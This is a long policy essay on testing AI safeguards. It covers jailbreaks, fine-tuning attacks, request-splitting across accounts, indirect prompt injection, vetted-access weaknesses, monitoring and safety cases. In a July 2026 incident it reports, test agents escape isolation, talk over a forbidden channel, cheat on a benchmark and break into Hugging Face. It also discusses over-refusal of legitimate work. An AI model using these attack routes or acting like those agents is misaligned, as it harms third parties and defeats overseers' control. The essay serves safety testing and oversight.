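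Cost is the remaining problem. Few small developers have a seven-figure computing budget, biologists to write training exercises or an in-house system like OpenAI's, yet small developers are often the ones whose whole business is open weights. However, removing the refusals and rerunning the dangerous-capability tests takes far less computing power than specialist training, and in OpenAI's biology study, removing the refusals and adding the browser accounted for most of the gain. TamperBench is free software that runs a set of attacks and scores the result from a single script. A small company could use it to produce a copy without refusals, then test that copy's knowledge of biology and hacking.

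Many small developers also start from someone else's open model. If the original developer has published a worst-case study, they can focus their testing on what their own training added. A company that trained the model to write better marketing copy has little to check. But if a company added a large collection of virology papers, as with METR's biology start-up, the original study does not cover its model.

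A small developer with a highly capable model of its own can use the cheap tests to reveal a danger but not to rule one out. If the copy without refusals already does well on dangerous tasks, the developer has found the danger and doesn't need to pay for more tests. If it does poorly but the model is otherwise near the frontier, specialist training might still change the result, so the developer needs either a partner who can do that training or a slower release. Thinking Machines suggests intermediate stages such as monitored hosting, fine-tuning on the provider's own computers and early access for vetted defenders. Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful because the developer can see what customers manage to teach the model and can still withdraw it.

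## Testing a model offered through a hosted service

When a model runs on its provider's servers, an attacker has to get past all of the provider's safeguards. The model may refuse, a filter may cut off the answer, and a monitor may flag the account. Staff may then close the account and block the method that worked. Testers need to attack this whole system, because a filter or monitor may stop a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals. An attacker may also be able to extract a dangerous plan in harmless-looking pieces from a model that refuses nearly every harmful request.

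The UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers.
2. List the safeguards the service will use.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

The first step is to turn the usage policy into a claim that testers can try to disprove. A rule that forbids hacking only covers how users should behave, so testers need a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from hacking with the model. If a tester manages to hack with the model, the safeguards don't meet that requirement.

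In the second step, the institute distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful help, and access safeguards, which stop people who would seek such help from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. The guidance does not cover protection against theft of the weights, so a provider has to test that separately. The institute asks that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

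OpenAI requires that malicious users be unable to use GPT‑6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, to build attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI planned for three disasters in particular: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Specific scenarios like these help testers, who can list the steps an attacker would need and try to get the model's help with each one.

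### Testing one layer at a time

Astra's safeguards work in layers. The last column of the table suggests a test for each.

| Layer | How it works for Astra | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines harmful requests, and declines more of them for accounts that look risky. | Send harmful requests with every filter off. |
| Activation classifiers | Small programs read the model's internal activity as it writes, and pause the answer for a second check if it seems about to turn harmful. | Count the harmful answers that get through, and measure how much text the user sees before the pause. |
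| Conversation filters | A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model judges them and blocks the dangerous ones. | Measure what each stage misses, and what the two miss together. |
| Account enforcement | Suspicious accounts get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. The result can be extra monitoring, stricter blocking or a ban. | Run a misuse campaign from test accounts and time the provider's reaction. |
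| Rapid response | A team on call around the clock investigates new jailbreaks and fixes them. | Report a working jailbreak without warning and time the fix. |

Testing each layer of a hosted service separately, such as the model and its filter, shows which ones prevent harmful outputs. It also exposes weaknesses in the model that a strong filter would hide, which matters because some products may not include the filter.

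The best-known figure for Astra comes from its first layer, where the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI used attacker models, including its automated red-teaming system GPT‑Red, to write a fixed set of prompts, and ran them without the production filters. On the most severe biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% for Sol to 98.2% for Astra. Training on the attackers' methods could have produced some of this improvement, so OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data.

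The two-stage filter needs a combined score because the second stage checks only the messages that the first one flags. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful messages and the second blocks 95% of those, the pair stops only about 90%. OpenAI measures the two stages together. Its test conversations include borderline cases from real traffic, cases its investigators have handled, and synthetic examples of misuse that has not yet appeared.

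### Testing the layers together

Refusals and filters need to be tested together, because their separate miss rates don't show how many attacks get past both. Astra's refusals missed 8.5% of the hacking jailbreaks. Suppose the filters miss 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 0.85% of the attacks get through (0.085 × 0.10). But if the filters miss every attack that the refusals miss, 8.5% get through.

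OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to try to make their failures independent. It then attacked the complete system with known jailbreaks, systematic variations of them and searches for new methods. For hacking, a jailbreak counted as successful if the model could then produce working attacks in ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no working attacks. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

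This pattern is expected if a provider fixes the vulnerabilities it finds. It also means that a model's resistance to old jailbreaks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

Combined tests should include attackers who split an attack into separate requests. OpenAI plans for users who spread individually acceptable requests over several sessions, accounts and products. A tester can imitate this by requesting the parts of an attack from five unconnected accounts and assembling them elsewhere. OpenAI has widened the context its monitors can see for users it considers high-risk, which should help once it suspects someone. But an attacker who keeps each account below the threshold may never trigger this closer monitoring, so testers should start from ordinary accounts.

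The test accounts must also be subject to bans. Providers often exempt their red-teamers so that work can continue, but the test then leaves out one of the service's safeguards. One solution is to exempt most testers and give a smaller group ordinary accounts, with instructions to record how many are banned.

### Letting attackers adapt

Real attackers can adapt when a model refuses, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't test. OpenAI therefore also ran automated attackers that read Astra's answers and changed tactics over several turns. If an attacker was allowed ten attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed a good deal from the ones used in its training.

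Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards before release, using both human experts and automated tools. OpenAI gave them a special interface that showed which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. With this information, which customers don't get, the testers could find weak points faster. OpenAI's internal attackers had an even bigger advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the rules its filters apply.

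OpenAI graded each reported jailbreak first on how wide a range of forbidden requests it got the model to answer, then on how much ability the model lost while answering that way. The loss matters because some jailbreaks rely on odd formats or elaborate role-play, and a model that answers in code words may write attacks that don't work. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but they may have found narrower ones, which could be enough for an attacker who needs help with a single step.

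Providers do not expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive. The useful result of a test is therefore the effort and resources a jailbreak required, such as the hours a skilled attacker needed, the computing power used and the number of accounts lost. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. This is a measure of OpenAI's search effort rather than of what an attacker would have to spend.

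A public bounty can supply some of the missing information because the provider does not choose the attackers. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a new set of input and output filters. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight levels of forbidden questions. Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. In an earlier bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but those filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

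Neither total measures the effort needed for one jailbreak, because the 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each and most of those hours went into failed attempts. A provider that runs a bounty should ask the winners how long they spent and what they tried first. It should also say whether the bounty used the same filters that customers face, since Anthropic's two rounds had quite different outcomes for systems with the same purpose.

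### Counting the legitimate work that safeguards block

A filter that blocked every message about viruses would pass every jailbreak test in biology, but it would also block harmless questions. Testers therefore need to send harmless requests through the same system, in the same configuration, and report those results alongside the jailbreak results. OpenAI says that the high scores of GPT‑6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, against jailbreaks may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

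Astra's biology results show the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested Astra's biological abilities, sent requests to a version with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

Most biology requests are harmless, so even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the safeguards perform as they did for SecureBio. They would block about 83 harmful requests and about 4,700 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocks would be mistakes. The real share is probably lower, because test sets tend to contain more suspicious-looking requests than ordinary traffic does. Even so, a provider can't decide how strict to be by looking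 at harmful requests alone.

OpenAI's own biology test shows a smaller decline. Astra answered 97.8% of harmless requests without needless refusal, compared with 98.9% for Sol. That test covered only the model's responses, whereas SecureBio tested a safeguarded configuration with different questions. OpenAI reports that, across all subjects, Astra is safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests than Sol. This overall result would mislead a biologist, so providers should report wrongly blocked requests separately for each field in which they have tightened the rules.

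Astra's safeguards hinder security workers most. When used without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently to fix it. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and that they might interrupt long-running work or tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. When that happens in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops.

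A wrongly refused question delays a user by a minute, while a false alarm five hours into an automated job may ruin the whole job. A test of single questions would miss that difference, so testers should run long, legitimate tasks in full and record how many finish. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* also points to a harm outside the service, since the restrictions would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks on them were increasing.

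### When the service offers fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model after the provider has tested it, so testers need to attack both the screening of the training data and the fine-tuned model.

Testers can begin by uploading plainly harmful training examples, which the provider's screening should reject. They can then teach the same behavior through examples that each look harmless, or train the model to answer in a code that the screening cannot read. If the service accepts the data, they should rerun the harmful requests on the fine-tuned model and compare its refusals with the original model's.

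Testing should also cover fine-tuning by honest customers, because it can weaken refusals unintentionally. Training on polite customer-service conversations, for example, may make a model more likely to comply with requests. Testers can fine-tune copies of the model on a few typical business datasets and check whether the copies still refuse harmful requests.

Testers should also recheck the filters after fine-tuning. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns they use differ between models. Fine-tuning might shift those patterns enough to make a classifier less accurate. A filter that uses only text would avoid this problem, but it could fail if the customer has taught the model to encode its responses. Finally, testers should try malicious fine-tuning through the service to see whether a customer could teach the model new dangerous skills.

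### When the model can use tools

A model that reads web pages and email can receive instructions from people other than its user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the model will read, such as an instruction on a web page to forward the user's files. The user is the victim, so checks on the user's identity or intentions do not help.

On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Attacks succeeded more often in tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. Given up to 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. The two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure counts single attempts. Gray Swan's figure is more useful for judging whether an assistant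 can safely read email from strangers, because a stranger can try more than once.

A model's tools can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, all of which could be completed safely. Without instructions about when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of the tests and Sol in 18.8%. With those instructions, which is the normal setting, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. The instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but made no clear difference to how often Astra disclosed data it should not have (4.3% without them and 4.5% with them). A tester who looked only at the overall rate would not notice that the instructions had failed to reduce these disclosures, one of the more serious problems.

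Monitoring can stop an action only if it works quickly. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour runs alongside Astra and can pause it, but Astra may take a harmful action first. Testers should measure what the model can delete, send or buy before the pause, as well as how often the monitor detects unauthorised behaviour.

Testers also need to repeat the test on each route into the service. OpenAI does not run this monitor on one of its older APIs, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On a newer API, the monitor still checks requests without a lasting conversation record, but it cannot join them into a full history or pause the conversation automatically. An attacker will choose the least protected route, which testing only in ChatGPT would miss.

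### Vetted access

Astra's advanced hacking functions went first to a small group of alpha testers and then to vetted defenders, through an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI found that Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks with Daybreak Blue, up from 2.4%. Its completion rate on simulated attacks, of the kind companies commission on themselves, rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Astra with Daybreak Blue still has some limits. It fully completed 3.5% of the advanced hacking requests, a set on which GPT‑5.6‑Cyber had a 95.0% completion rate. Testers of a vetted tier therefore need to check both that the model now helps with the approved work and that it still refuses requests outside it.

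Vetting can matter even more in biology. OpenAI trained GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5, a model for life-science research, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and made trusted access its primary safeguard. Jailbreak-testing such a model on those questions would be nearly pointless, because it has few refusals to bypass. The successor followed on 30 October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the same four tests for Critical biological ability that the company had used on Astra, and has separate sections on trust-based access and on the model's own behaviour and safeguards. The capability tests show how much damage a failure of vetting could do, but not how likely such a failure is.

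Vetting can fail by letting in the wrong person. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the proposed users, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Testers can test each requirement, for example by applying from an invented laboratory with a convincing website, in the name of a scientist who has left the institution, or from a real laboratory with a purpose unrelated to its work. They should also count the honest applicants who fail the checks, particularly those from small or little-known institutions.

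The second way is to break into an approved user's account, which lets an outsider get the weaker refusals without passing any check. Testers can try to steal credentials through fake login pages, take over an open session, and exploit the account recovery process. OpenAI gives only ordinary access to individual Daybreak members who haven't turned on its stronger account security, and testers should confirm that this restriction works on every product.

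An approved user may also misuse the model. This is the hardest case to detect, since a virologist's normal questions look much like the ones the filters are meant to block. OpenAI still monitors users in its vetted programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. A good test would give a few trusted insiders approved accounts and have them gradually shift their requests from their stated project towards something forbidden. The monitor would need to compare those requests with the purpose on their application, as well as with a general list of banned topics.

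The approved group tends to grow, so testers have to update their assumptions. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* announced on 11 September 2026 that the model was leaving its research preview and opening to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added a plan for academic laboratories on 15 October. A university laboratory may have visiting students, shared computers and no security staff, so tests based on a large drug company's accounts would not cover it.

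Anthropic kept the group much smaller for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners early access to look for flaws in software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that picks its partners has less need to test an application form but more reason to examine the partners' own security, including which employees can use the model and who can see the flaws it finds. Until Mozilla fixed the 271 vulnerabilities, a list of them would have been valuable to an attacker with no access to the model.

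### The argument for giving defenders the model first

Mythos Preview's limited release is based on the idea that defenders benefit from a head start. In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues modeled this as a three-player game. An AI lab decides when to give its new model to a defender and to an attacker, who then race to patch or exploit flaws.

The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take time to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the model. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average.

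The paper's estimates for Mythos Preview give the attacker a weekly chance of 0.31 of finding a flaw and 0.26 of building an exploit. For the defender, the chances are 0.31 for finding it, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it, and shipping takes one more week. For a single flaw, and leaving out the attacker's option of copying from a patch:

- With Mythos Preview, the attacker takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.
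- With Mythos Preview, the defender takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.
- With the older Opus 4.6, the attacker takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks.

If the attacker and defender get the new model at the same time, the attacker usually finishes about three weeks ahead. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes about a week and a half ahead and can start protecting users.

The full game covers two software flaws over 48 weeks, with users who take about nine weeks to install a patch. Switching both sides from GPT‑4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought the frequency back to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied their estimates for each of four successive model releases, using a single flaw. Some period of early access was the lab's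 best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

The direction of this result is more convincing than the figure of 24 weeks. Five copies of GPT‑5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. The best length also depends on how much the lab loses by delaying, which is unknown. The researchers chose a value for that loss from the range where a medium-length window is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks.

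The analysis also assumes that the attacker cares only about doing damage, which exaggerates the threat, and that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which exaggerates the defence. The assumption that the attacker stays one generation behind until the lab opens access is more doubtful. A stolen Glasswing account would end the defender's head start over whoever held it, and a rival's model would also end the head start. The UK institute has found that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a 24-week head start (about five and a half months) might end before the lab opened access.

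The attacker's lead also depends on which models the two sides use. By the same calculation, a defender with GPT‑4o would have shipped a patch in about 35 weeks, while an attacker with GPT‑4o would have needed about 39 weeks to produce an exploit. According to these estimates, better models have sped up the attacker's steps more than the defender's, but a future model that was especially good at writing and testing patches could reverse that.

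The game leaves out safeguards, so a public release in it gives the attacker everything the defender has. Astra's release tried to keep defenders ahead in another way, by offering the public a version that refuses most attack work and vetted defenders a version that does it. If the refusals, filters and bans hold, defenders keep an advantage after the general release. A lab that wants to rely on this needs evidence from tests of the whole system. Without that evidence, it has a stronger reason to keep the first group of users small.

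### Old attacks and the wrong configuration

A fixed set of jailbreaks becomes less informative as models change, and it can overstate a new model's robustness from the start. If testers collect 100 attacks that all worked on last year's model, that model will score zero on them, and almost any new model will look better because nobody chose the attacks to beat it. The gap between 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra is partly due to this selection. OpenAI acknowledges that its prompts were designed to break earlier models and that low scores for those models were to be expected.

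Astra's improvement is probably real, since it also did better against attackers that adapt. But the gap would shrink if the attackers had spent as long on Astra as on its predecessors. Providers can keep old attacks to check that fixed vulnerabilities stay fixed, and build a new set against the current model to estimate how well it resists today's attackers. They should date both sets and avoid comparing models on attacks developed against only one of them.

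The other common mistake is to test one configuration and ship another. The 91.5% figure was measured on Astra without its production filters, so customers face more obstacles than it reflects. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, the results it showed for Astra's hacking ability applied to Daybreak Blue access, not the default service. A reader who combined the two results would be matching one product's refusals with a different product's abilities.

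Testing a model without its production safeguards can itself be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI had switched off these safeguards for testing when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, a report on the production service would have missed the risk of testing without them.

A provider can avoid most of this confusion by recording the model version, active filters, account type and interface with every score. After launch, it can buy an ordinary subscription and repeat a sample of the tests through the public product. Unlike tests on an internal copy, these would catch a filter that somebody forgot to switch back on.

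## Testing a model kept in-house or released for research

A developer might expect an unreleased model to need less testing, because the public cannot jailbreak it and the company can switch it off at any time. Partnership on AI's grid, which sets lighter duties for closed and research releases, seems to rest on the same reasoning.

Keeping a model in-house removes outside misusers, but someone could still steal it, staff could misuse it, and the model itself could do harm during training, evaluation or internal use. In some ways an unreleased model is more dangerous than a released one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains why the company controls research use so strictly. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models at this stage have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers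 also run them in larger groups than the public can, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves far more actions than people could check one by one.

### Theft and misuse by staff

Testing whether a model could be stolen mostly means attacking the company's systems. Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist for closed frontier models lists penetration tests as a baseline practice, along with checks for data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to manipulate the model. How much protection the weights need depends on what a thief could do with them. A company that will never publish its weights may not want to pay for a full malicious fine-tuning study, but it can cheaply remove the refusals from a copy and rerun the dangerous-capability tests. If the copy does very badly on them, a theft would probably do little harm beyond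 the commercial loss.

Misuse by staff is harder to test, because researchers often have good reasons to use versions that refuse nothing. A developer can give a trusted employee an ordinary staff account and have that person request forbidden help, try to reach the unrestricted versions, and record what the company notices. OpenAI applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyday staff use as to public use. It can therefore learn something about everyday staff use by testing the public filters, but nothing about researchers who work with unfiltered copies.

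### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability. For the tests, it had reduced their safeguards and cut them off from the internet. The models got past this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release and that was about the same scale as GPT‑5.6 Sol.

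Some models working as separate agents on a hacking test went looking for the answers elsewhere and attacked another company without being told to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through a channel they were not supposed to have. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from a separate investigation by METR, in which 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and over 700 took part in the attack. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join.

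The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents already had the answers they needed but continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had got them.

A test scheduled just before release could not have prevented this, since the main model was never going to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that the trouble arose much earlier in development than when outside evaluators usually see a model. OpenAI's review supports this, as it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded them.

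OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the monitoring it already used on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents. A capability test has to remove refusals, but it can keep the monitor, because monitoring need not lower the model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

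People also missed the warning signs. One OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The staff who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that humans had lowered the guardrails and decided to keep going after the warning signs. The timeline largely supports his account, though better supervision would not have removed the tendency to cheat that the model had learned in training.

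After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which suggests that tests of a product can greatly understate the risk in the laboratory.

### When OpenAI now tests

OpenAI's November account divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

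| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and study it in isolated systems. | Isolation and monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolation. |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code. | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring | Before this stage, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and replays records of staff coding work. |
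| External deployment | Customers use it. | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation of suspicious users | Before this stage, automated attackers test the safeguards, and outside organisations test the most capable models. |

The second row is the most useful for planning tests. Staff give a model access to systems that few customers ever will, so some tests that used to be run just before a public release now have to be run earlier. OpenAI also checks at this point how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. The main gap is probably in testing how agents behave as a group. The July agents influenced one another over days, and replaying one employee's coding session would not reproduce that.

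Replaying situations in which a model is already known to have misbehaved also provides little evidence of how well a monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. In a separate case, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which an unreleased model had taken misaligned actions while staff were using it. A new monitoring system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity. But in one missed case, the model had tried, unsuccessfully and for no good reason, to get into computing resources that belonged to other employees, which a security team might consider more serious.

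Isolation had not been enough to contain the July models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools. This monitoring was already in place on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

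Fifteen minutes is much better than eight days. The two and a half hours are less reassuring, because in August OpenAI had told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was one of those. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time it takes someone to give the order, so a drill should time the whole sequence, from the model's first forbidden action to its last output.

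### Safety cases for training

A safety case for a release covers a finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

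The model in question does not exist yet, which is part of the difficulty. Tests of an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, give some idea of how the next one will behave, but further training may change that behavior. The argument for continuing therefore has to rely heavily on evidence that the isolation will hold and that the monitor will detect it if the isolation fails. A developer can collect this evidence before the run starts by red-teaming the laboratory.

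The guidelines also set out who has to be convinced. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process works like this:

1. The training team writes an argument that covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
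5. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

This last rule might have helped in May. The team that noticed the agents' messages would have had a written claim that the agents could not communicate, and so a clear reason to report that the claim was false. People are more likely to set aside an observation that only looks odd than one that contradicts a written claim.

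The obvious weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Whoever writes the dissent report also works there and may later need the training team's goodwill. OpenAI proposes giving auditors enough access to check the argument and holding the leaders of a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is no record yet of how often anyone uses the veto.

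*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes four claims that such an argument should establish about one danger, a model that tries to subvert its developer's control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. Testers who receive only the finished model can test the second claim and part of the fourth. They need training records and logs of staff use to test the first and third, and a developer has to start keeping these long before it plans a release.

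### Rules for use behind closed doors

OpenAI adopted these practices voluntarily, and it can drop them. Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. The July incident strongly supports this argument. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation, and a law that took effect only at release would never have applied to the main model involved. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have to follow safety rules even if they never sell anything, for much the same reason.

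California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it lets them decide how thoroughly to test.

One objection is cost. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring, and it reports that the wider changes have brought significant cost and delay to its research. A rule that applied to every experiment would also burden universities and small companies whose models could not break into anything. Legislators could avoid most of this burden with a capability floor. OpenAI already sets one for itself, requiring monitoring of training and evaluation with tools only for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol.

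Secrecy is a more difficult objection, because an inspector who can examine an unreleased model also sees the company's research and the holes in its defences, and every additional person with access could leak them. However, OpenAI has begun to let outsiders in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which includes a secure on-site environment and protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. If a company can arrange this voluntarily, secrecy is a poor reason to have no inspections, though it is a reason to design them carefully.

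*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a scheme that would reveal even less. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a model's exact weights without disclosing them. For a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and up to 90 later, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

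The proposal would protect testers' time from commercial deadlines. It would not have stopped the July incident, though, because it exempts safety testing and further training, and the models were undergoing a safety test when they broke out. Any rule on internal use needs to cover the tests themselves, at least by requiring isolation and working monitors whenever a highly capable model has tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* itself calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, so the disagreement may be mostly about who checks that they do.

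### When a research release needs only light testing

Research groups often have small budgets and no safety staff. Light testing is often enough for their models, but the justification has to come from the model or how people will use it, not from the label "research".

A very small language model is the easiest to test. If it can barely write a coherent paragraph, a short screening for dangerous knowledge will confirm that there is nothing for experts to examine. The screening is still worth doing, because a small model trained on specialist data can be good at one thing even if it does poorly at everything else.

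A hosted demonstration can also justify lighter testing, since the researchers can limit who uses it and shut it down. Stanford took down its public demo of Alpaca soon after launching it in 2023, because of its cost and its weak content filters. But the training data and code stayed online, so anyone with the underlying Llama weights could rebuild the model, which the researchers had reported making for less than $600. Before relying on the ability to shut down a demo, researchers should check whether others could rebuild the model from what they have published.

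A variant of a tested model also needs little testing if the new training doesn't involve a dangerous subject. For example, a university that retrains an open model to summarise court judgments can test the original and the variant on the same harmful requests and a few dangerous tasks, then investigate any large difference in scores.

None of these reasons applies to a capable model whose weights are published online, which needs the same tests as any other open-weight release. They also don't apply to a model designed for a hazardous field, even if it can't hold a conversation.

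### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model of this kind. It reads and writes DNA, and researchers can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to design new sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it with partners including Nvidia in February 2025, along with its weights, code and training data. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate, its training took

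6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That threshold concerns general-purpose models in any case, so it would miss Evo 2 twice over.

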